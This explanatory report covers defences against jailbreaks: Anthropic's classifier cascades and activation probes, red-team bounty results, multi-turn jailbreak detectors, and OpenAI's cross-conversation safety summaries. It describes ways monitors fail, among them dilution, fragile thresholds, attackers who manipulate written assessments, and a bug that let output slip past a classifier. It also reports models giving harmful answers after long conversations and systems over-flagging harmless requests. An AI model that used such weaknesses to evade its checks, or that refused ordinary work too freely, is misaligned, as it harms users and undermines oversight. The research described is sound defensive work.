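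Red-teamers in the bounty programme found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries against the cascade. None of their jailbreaks got the system to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. However, Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for this system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

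### Reading the model's activations

The researchers then made the first stage much cheaper by using the activations that the guarded model already computes while it writes. A linear probe is a simple formula that turns these numbers into a score:

pₜ = σ(Wᵀψₜ + b).

Here ψₜ is the list of activations at token t from all the model's layers. W contains one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. Training sets the values of W and b. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and adds b to get a logit, zₜ, which can be positive or negative. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts the logit into a probability, so a logit of 0 becomes 50% and a logit of 2 becomes 88%.

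A single token can produce a misleadingly high score. During training, the researchers therefore averaged the logits of the latest M tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / M, with m = M = 16.

Suppose 15 tokens have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of 8. The token with a logit of 8 would, on its own, give a probability of harm of more than 99.9%, but the average logit is −3.25, which gives about 4%. If all 16 tokens had a logit of 2, the average would also be 2, which gives 88%. Averaging therefore makes the result depend more on sustained evidence than on a single alarming word. In practice, the software keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

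Training raised another difficulty. Each example had one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful exchange often begins harmlessly. If half the conversations that began with Andersen's tale ended in an insult, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% while the user was still telling the story. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave each position a weight in the training error:

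wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ),

where the sum covers all positions in the exchange and τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. With only two positions, whose average logits were −4 and 2, the second would get more than 99% of the weight. The probe can then score the harmless beginning as harmless with hardly any penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless conversation is costly, as it should be when one flag stops the answer.

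The researchers estimated that, for a medium-sized open model, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate small classifier needs about 8 billion. On stored jailbreak attempts, the probe did almost as well as the larger of the cascade's two classifiers, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe's errors overlapped less with the larger classifier's than the smaller classifier's did, so it is useful to combine the probe with the larger classifier.

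In the final system, the probe checks everything. If its score passes a threshold, the software sends the exchange to an external classifier and combines the two logits:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier).

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this system and found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. Nobody in the trial found a universal jailbreak.

### Costs and flag rates

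The next table compares the four systems. Costs are relative to the old design, which has a cost of 100.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Cost | Refusals per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 730 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 380 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 360 |
| Probe with external classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 500 |

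The first Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, while Anthropic says the new system adds roughly 1%. The final system uses about one-fortieth of the compute that the exchange classifier uses on its own.

Refusals fell by less than the 87% Anthropic reports. That figure compares a rate of 0.38% for the first generation with 0.05% for the new system, but the two rates were measured differently. The 0.38% was the increase in refusals for a chemical-weapons classifier on 5,000 conversations. The 0.05% comes from a month in which the new system ran on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and recorded what it would have refused. In the researchers' own comparison of the four systems, the rate fell from 0.073% to 0.050%, a drop of about a third. The final system also refused more than the cascade did.

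Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, while Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused. Under the second definition, some of the 500 refusals per million queries may have been correct. If 10 in every million queries sought weapons information and the system caught all of them, the other 490 refusals would be false positives. Precision would be 2%, but the system would still refuse fewer than one in 2,000 harmless queries.

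### Results since January 2026

In December 2025, shortly before the new classifiers appeared, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that safeguards had improved but that every system it tested could still be bypassed (UKTN, *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds*, 2025). In February 2026, the institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against what it called "the best defended systems". These findings and the footnote about outside experts are good reasons not to treat a clean bounty result as a guarantee.

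Counting only universal jailbreaks also leaves out attacks that may matter. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after a reported jailbreak. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic called it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and still said that nobody had found a universal one against Mythos. Those statements can both be true, but the government evidently considered a narrow jailbreak serious enough to act on.

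A failure outside the classifiers came to light in August. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the classifiers did not run on these chats for eleven months. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that after finding the gap, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, although the risk remained "low". The gap is not evidence of how accurate the classifiers are, but because they were not running, they could not protect those chats, however low their miss rate in trials.

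Researchers had found a smaller problem of this kind in the 2025 bounty. One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but a software error had let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues recommend testing the whole product as well as the classifier.

Anthropic has since extended the approach to cybersecurity, where the same knowledge can help attackers and defenders. It set a larger safety margin for Claude Fable 5 than for its other models, so the classifiers block more borderline requests. Anthropic also relies on access controls, safety training and later review of conversations, so the classifiers do not have to catch everything.

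### From weapons to insults

A policy on weapons information can be fairly narrow, because experts can list the steps that would help someone build a weapon and a grader can check whether an answer includes them. No similar list exists for insults. The annotators of the hate groups' tweets were unanimous on fewer than half of them, and people would probably disagree more about a joke about a manager. A bounty programme for insults would therefore need a panel of reviewers and a rule for split votes before it could count successes.

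The idea of a universal jailbreak is also poorly suited to offensive content, because a system could pass Anthropic's test and still protect poorly against insults. Sharma and colleagues reason that a weapon requires many steps, so an attacker who gets only some of the answers may fail. They use a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, based on their most successful participant. If the steps are independent, the chance of ten detailed answers in a row is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Someone who wants to humiliate a colleague needs only one answer, so their chance would still be 60%.

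False positives would probably also be harder to control in a classifier for mockery. Few people discuss nerve agents at work, while jokes, complaints and unflattering comparisons are common. Refusal rates in the weapons trials were low partly because little ordinary conversation resembles the prohibited content, so a company could not expect a mockery classifier to produce as few as 500 flags per million. The rate can be very high when a broad policy is applied to fiction. In an earlier audit, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 69% of the television scripts.

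The exchange classifier is still promising for the office example because it receives the information that separate checks lack. Researchers could test it directly with pairs of conversations that end in the same answer. In one, the answer would follow Andersen's tale and a request about the manager. In the other, it would follow a request for a scene in a comic novel with invented characters. Reviewers would label both conversations, and researchers would compare the exchange classifier with one that receives only the answer. The answer-only classifier would have to give both conversations the same score, so any correct distinction would have to come from the context.

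## Benchmarks and deployments of conversation monitoring

An exchange classifier uses earlier turns to interpret the latest answer, while conversation monitoring judges a whole conversation, or several by one user together. Designers of conversation monitors have to decide how much earlier text to score, and several research groups measured the effects of that choice in 2026.

### How much text to score

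A monitor can score the latest message, a window of recent turns, or the whole transcript, or it can update an estimate of risk after each turn.

Scoring only the latest message takes the least compute, but that message may refer to something the user named earlier. *CoSafe* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,400 dialogues whose final question refers back in this way. In the paper's opening example, the user wants insults for someone with schizophrenia, but the last message mentions only "a person with this condition", so a check that receives only that message cannot identify the condition.

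Earlier turns can also make a model safer. Yu and colleagues compared the dialogues with single-message versions of the same requests on five small open models. In the dialogues, the share of harmful answers rose from 14.5% to 39.4% for Llama 2 but fell from 34.9% to 11.0% for Llama 3. They suggest that Llama 3 refused more often and that the extra context sometimes helped models avoid a harmful answer.

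A window keeps the cost down, but anything older than the window is lost. The whole transcript loses nothing, though a long conversation costs more to process and may contain a great deal of irrelevant text. With a running estimate, the monitor can raise an alarm before the conversation ends. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, define the risk after turn t as

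pₜ = P(jailbreak | x₁, …, xₜ),

where x₁ to xₜ are the turns so far. The alarm goes off at the first turn for which pₜ reaches a threshold τ.

Suppose the employee tells the story of the emperor in the first of 20 exchanges, each 300 tokens long, and the monitor runs after every exchange.

| Text scored each time | Tokens processed in total | Is the story available later? |
|---|---|---|
| Latest exchange | 6,000 | No |
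| Last four exchanges | 22,200 | Only up to the fourth exchange |
| Whole transcript | 63,000 | Yes |
| Latest exchange and a running estimate | 6,000, plus the stored estimate | Only if the estimate records it |

Software can reuse some earlier calculations, so the real differences in computation may be smaller. The last row matters especially for insults. A fairy tale poses no risk, so a monitor that stored only a risk score would keep almost nothing of it. To recognise the joke later, the monitor would need a record of what the story was about.

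### AUROC and F1

Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, counting a tie as half. If two harmful conversations score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the harmful conversation scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a result below 0.5 means that harmless conversations tend to score higher.

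AUROC measures only the ranking, so a detector can have a high AUROC and still do badly at the threshold a company has chosen. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, measures performance at one threshold. Like precision, it depends on the share of harmful conversations in the test set.

### Whether more context helps

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) tested the same detector with different amounts of context. The detector calculates a gradient, the direction in which a model's weights would have to change to make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure". Harmful requests tend to produce similar gradients, so the detector scores a text by how closely its gradient matches the average for known harmful requests.

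The researchers ran the detector on windows of the user's messages and scored each conversation by its highest-scoring window. They used 537 jailbreak conversations written by people and 149 successful ones produced by an automated method that escalates gradually. For comparison, they used 2,000 real chats from WildChat, a public collection, matched in length to the human-written jailbreaks. The table gives the AUROC for two models.

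| User messages in each window | Human-written attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | Automated attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | Human-written attacks, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| All | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

On Llama, adding context made the detector worse, even for conversations with at least seven user messages, where the AUROC fell from 0.86 for single messages to 0.74 for the full history. Sheta and colleagues attribute the decline to dilution, meaning that harmless messages pull the gradient away from the harmful direction. Their explanation does not fit Qwen, on which the full history did slightly better than any window.

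The automated attacks were harder to detect because their messages were polite and formal, and the harmful content appeared mostly in the model's answers. The detector never receives those answers, because it is designed to run before the model responds. The results are therefore good evidence that simply joining more messages together can weaken this kind of detector, but much weaker evidence about classifiers that read both sides of a conversation and can learn which earlier turns matter.

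Even the best setting in the table would be hard to use, because it caught 51% of the human-written attacks while wrongly flagging 10% of the real chats. The researchers found some jailbreak attempts among the WildChat conversations they had counted as harmless, so the detector's actual false positive rate may be somewhat lower.

### Running scores and guard models

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) tested a running score based on three signals: how far the conversation has moved from its original subject, how much sensitive information the model has disclosed, and how much less often it now refuses.

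The researchers generated attacks of eight user turns and paired them with harmless conversations of the same length on similar topics. A weighted average of the three signals had an AUROC of only 0.598. A small neural network that processed the signals turn by turn, along with other features such as the length of each answer, reached 0.993. When a language model paraphrased the conversation templates, the network's AUROC fell to 0.829, so it had partly learnt the original wording. A version trained to rely less on the type of attack scored 0.919 on both sets.

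The network was less reliable on unfamiliar attacks. When Mishra and colleagues left one of the three types out of its training, the AUROC on the missing type was 1.000, 0.447 or 0.000, depending on the type. A score of zero means the network rated every harmless conversation as more suspicious than every attack. In that type, the attacks gradually collected facts about invented people, while the harmless conversations were about famous people such as Marie Curie. The software recognised more names in the harmless conversations and treated them as more sensitive.

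Change of subject was also a poor warning sign. In a test against real chats, the weighted average had an AUROC of 0.083, because the harmless chats changed subject more than the attacks. By this measure, the employee who moves from a fairy tale to the head of department would look much like someone who moves from one to a shopping list.

Mishra and colleagues also tested two guard models on whole transcripts. On the paraphrased conversations, which now included five types of attack, the smallest version of Llama Guard 3 had an AUROC of 0.996 and the smallest Qwen3Guard had 0.992. The researchers then tested both models on 750 attacks from a collection based on CoSafe and 222 real chats, all with three user turns. Llama Guard's AUROC fell to 0.695, while Qwen3Guard's was 0.997.

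Mishra and colleagues describe the 750 attacks as human-authored, but Yu and colleagues made the CoSafe dialogues mainly by having GPT-4 expand single harmful prompts. They edited dialogues by hand only when GPT-4's safeguards interfered. Llama Guard's drop in score therefore shows that a nearly perfect score on one artificial collection may not carry over to another, but not how well either guard model recognises attacks that people write themselves.

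The published error rates also conflict with Qwen3Guard's AUROC of 0.997. At a threshold that caught 90% of the attacks, both guard models reportedly flagged every harmless chat. If so, the other 10% of attacks scored lower than every harmless chat, which would limit the AUROC to at most 0.90. The two Qwen3Guard figures therefore cannot describe the same scores. The researchers do not explain the discrepancy, and a company should not choose Qwen3Guard because of the 0.997 alone.

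The small network's results show why the threshold matters as much as how well a monitor ranks attacks above harmless chats. The network had an AUROC of 0.919 on the CoSafe attacks, but at the threshold the researchers had chosen using artificial conversations they had created, it caught only 21% of those attacks and wrongly flagged 1.8% of the real chats.

### Detectors trained on whole conversations

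Hu and colleagues work for Zscaler, a security vendor with a commercial interest in showing that ordinary models need a specialised detector. Their detector first converts each turn separately into a numerical summary. A second part then compares the summaries and can look up individual words in any turn.

A standard language model compares every token with every other token, so 24 turns of 256 tokens would need about 38 million comparisons in each layer. Processing the turns separately reduces that to about 1.6 million, and the second part adds relatively few. The saving depends partly on cutting every turn to 256 tokens and keeping only the latest 24 turns, so if the employee pasted in a full translation of Andersen's tale, the detector would lose most of it.

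The researchers tested the detector on 14,038 conversations, of which 5,856 were jailbreaks.

| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, last four turns | 36.2% | 3.4% | 0.514 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, whole conversation, majority of three judgments | 37.0% | 3.2% | 0.523 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% | 0.869 |
| Zscaler's detector | 92.1% | 2.8% | 0.939 |

Llama did hardly any better with the whole conversation than with four turns, so the short window was probably not the main reason it missed so many attacks. How a detector combines the turns also affects its accuracy. When Hu and colleagues replaced the second part of their system with a simple average of the turn summaries, recall fell to 75.6% and the false positive rate rose to 4.6%.

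Zscaler's detector also had an advantage over the general models because it was trained on 98,626 conversations that included the same broad kinds of attack as the test. The researchers removed duplicates, but a detector can still benefit from familiar patterns. Precision was 95.9% in a test where 42% of the conversations were attacks. If only one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, the same error rates would give a precision of about 3%.

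Hu and colleagues define a running risk and an early alarm, but their main experiment classifies each conversation only once, just before the model's final answer. The experiment therefore does not test how early the detector would raise an alarm.

*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) has the model itself assess the conversation before every answer. The model lists signs of manipulation, such as a false claim of authority, and rates the plausibility of both a harmless and a harmful reading of the user's purpose. It then gives the conversation a risk score from 1 to 5. It answers normally at 1 or 2, answers with caution at 3, and declines at 4 or 5.

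Miah and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to do this and tested it against seven automated multi-turn attack methods, using 120 harmful requests. The average attack success rate fell from 74.9% to 14.5%. The best of six other defences left it at 31.4%. The success rates of the two attack methods not used in training fell from 80.8% to 20.0% and from 48.3% to 19.2%.

The trained model answered 93.3% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects in full, about the same as the original model, while the best rival defence answered only 53.1%. Each request was a single message, so these results do not show whether the model wrongly becomes suspicious during a long harmless conversation. The model almost never listed signs of manipulation in ordinary multi-turn chats, but those chats avoided sensitive subjects.

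The assessment adds an average of 251 tokens to each turn of a harmless conversation and 521 to each turn of an attack. Miah and colleagues warn that attackers could design messages to avoid the 11 listed signs or try to manipulate the written assessment.

Comparing two readings would suit the office joke, because the same scene could be harmless comedy or an attack on a colleague. But Miah and colleagues trained and tested the model on harmful requests from two standard collections, using attacks that other models generated. Neither they nor Hu and colleagues measured how well a system recognises an insult that depends on an earlier story.

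### Synthetic and real conversations

Researchers generate conversations because real attacks are rare in most chat logs, the logs are private, and a generated attack comes with a label. At least 3,211 of the 5,856 jailbreaks in Zscaler's test were generated, most of them to cover tactics that the researchers found too rare in existing collections.

The harmless conversations may be harder to imitate. Sheta and colleagues also compared the human-written attacks with 183 harmless chats that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote on subjects such as cooking and travel. With a three-message window, the AUROC was 0.98 against these generated chats and 0.76 against the real ones. A threshold that flagged 8.7% of the generated chats flagged 91% of the real ones.

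The generated chats were also shorter, which may account for some of the gap. Much of the rest is probably because the WildChat conversations included role-play, angry messages and questions on sensitive subjects, while the generated ones were polished and stayed on topic.

A small change to a threshold can greatly change how many real chats a monitor flags. In another experiment, Mishra and colleagues applied one version of their network to 1,000 real chats. A threshold of 0.476 flagged all of them, while 0.492 flagged none. Nearly all the scores must have fallen within that range, so a slight change in how people used the product could cause many false positives.

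A company should therefore set its thresholds using harmless conversations from its own product. For an office assistant, these would have to include complaints about managers, affectionate teasing and requests for help with a leaving speech, because almost any monitor for insults would look accurate if it were tested only on polite questions about expenses.

### Long conversations in ChatGPT

Some companies already use context from long conversations. OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) after several cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. According to THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features*, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work in short conversations but can become less reliable in long ones. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is getting better at knowing when you need real human support* quotes OpenAI's example that ChatGPT may correctly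 suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages might give an answer that breaks its safety rules.

OpenAI had little reason to invent this weakness, so the statement is good evidence that the problem existed. It does not show how long a conversation had to be or how often the safeguards failed. OpenAI also said that some harmful content had got through because a classifier underestimated how serious it was, an error that can happen in a conversation of any length.

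A monitor can send a flagged conversation to a different model instead of blocking it. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that the company would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. If a conversation is sent there by mistake, the user may lose only some time.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reported that an update had led to 65% to 80% fewer answers that fell short of the company's standards. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* adds that OpenAI considered the updated model more than 95% reliable in longer, difficult conversations.

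OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) extends this work across separate conversations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short notes, called safety summaries, about earlier signs of danger. If the user later asks a question that looks ordinary but could be dangerous given those signs, ChatGPT can use the notes to respond more cautiously.

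OpenAI measured how often the model gave the intended safe answer in difficult cases written for the purpose.

| Kind of test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% improvement | 16% improvement |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% improvement | 52% improvement |

OpenAI does not give the rates before and after the change. If a 50% improvement is relative, it could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, and the second result would leave far fewer unsafe answers. The company also chose the cases and scored the answers itself. The figures are reasonable evidence that the updates helped, but they cannot show how reliable ChatGPT is in everyday use.

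The improvements concern suicide, self-harm and violence towards others. OpenAI says it may later try similar methods for biology and cybersecurity, but it does not mention offensive language. The same method would be harder to justify for insults, even if it worked just as well, because missing a joke about a manager usually does much less damage than missing a connection between two conversations a week apart when a person's safety can depend on it.

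### False positives over a conversation

A small error rate adds up when a monitor checks every exchange, just as a small chance of success adds up over repeated jailbreak attempts. If the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless exchanges, and the errors are independent, about 2% of harmless 20-exchange conversations contain at least one false positive. For 100-exchange conversations, it is about 9.5%. Someone who has fifty harmless 20-exchange conversations in a year has about a 63% chance of at least one false positive.

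The errors are unlikely to be independent. A crime novelist may trigger the same classifier many times in one evening, while someone who asks about recipes may never trigger it. If errors affected either every exchange in a conversation or none, only 0.1% of conversations would contain any. The true figure for 20 exchanges is probably between 0.1% and 2%, but the same people would repeatedly get false positives.

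To guarantee that no more than 0.1% of harmless 20-exchange conversations are wrongly flagged, a company would need a false positive rate of about 0.005% per exchange. It could instead judge each conversation once, at the end, but by then the user would have received every answer. A late judgment is still useful if the company only wants to choose conversations for human review.

The consequences of a mistaken flag also depend on what the product does next. One overly cautious answer is a minor nuisance, but if the product also saves a note about the flag, that error can make later answers overly cautious too.

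### The objection to keeping notes on users

People tell chatbots about illness, grief and anger, sometimes because they do not want to tell anyone they know. A company's note that a user may be suicidal or violent is highly sensitive and can do harm if it is wrong, if it leaks or if the company later uses it for something else. Some people may also stop asking for help if they expect the company to keep a record. Players of AI Dungeon objected strongly when they learnt that staff might read their private stories, even though the stories were fiction.

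OpenAI says that safety summaries are short and factual, that it keeps them only for a limited time, and that ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. They are not meant for personalisation or general memory. Mental health experts advised the company on when to create them and how long to consider them. OpenAI also found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers written with and without the summaries.

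These limits reduce the risk, but outsiders cannot check them in any detail. OpenAI does not say how long it keeps the notes or whether users can see, correct or delete them. Users who do not know that a note exists cannot challenge it if, for example, it misreads their description of a character in a novel.

The notes are not always accurate either. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy average could mean that about two thirds of the notes scored 4 and the rest scored 5, or that about one in six scored 1, the lowest score, and the rest scored 5. The second possibility would be much more worrying for the people concerned, and the average alone does not rule it out.

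Human review can correct some mistakes, but it requires another person to read the conversation. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a separate system that looks for policy violations with classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and other tools. Trained staff then assess flagged activity along with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. OpenAI limits the staff's access to user information and lets people appeal against its decisions. It notifies the police when it believes there is an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

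Such a system would be excessive for office humour. An employer's notes on which staff had mocked their managers could easily do more harm than the jokes. The company with the office assistant could limit its monitor to the current conversation, which the model already needs to write its next answer. The monitor would then miss an employee who told the emperor's story on Monday and asked for the sketch in a new conversation on Tuesday, but the story could not prime Tuesday's answer unless the assistant remembers earlier conversations.
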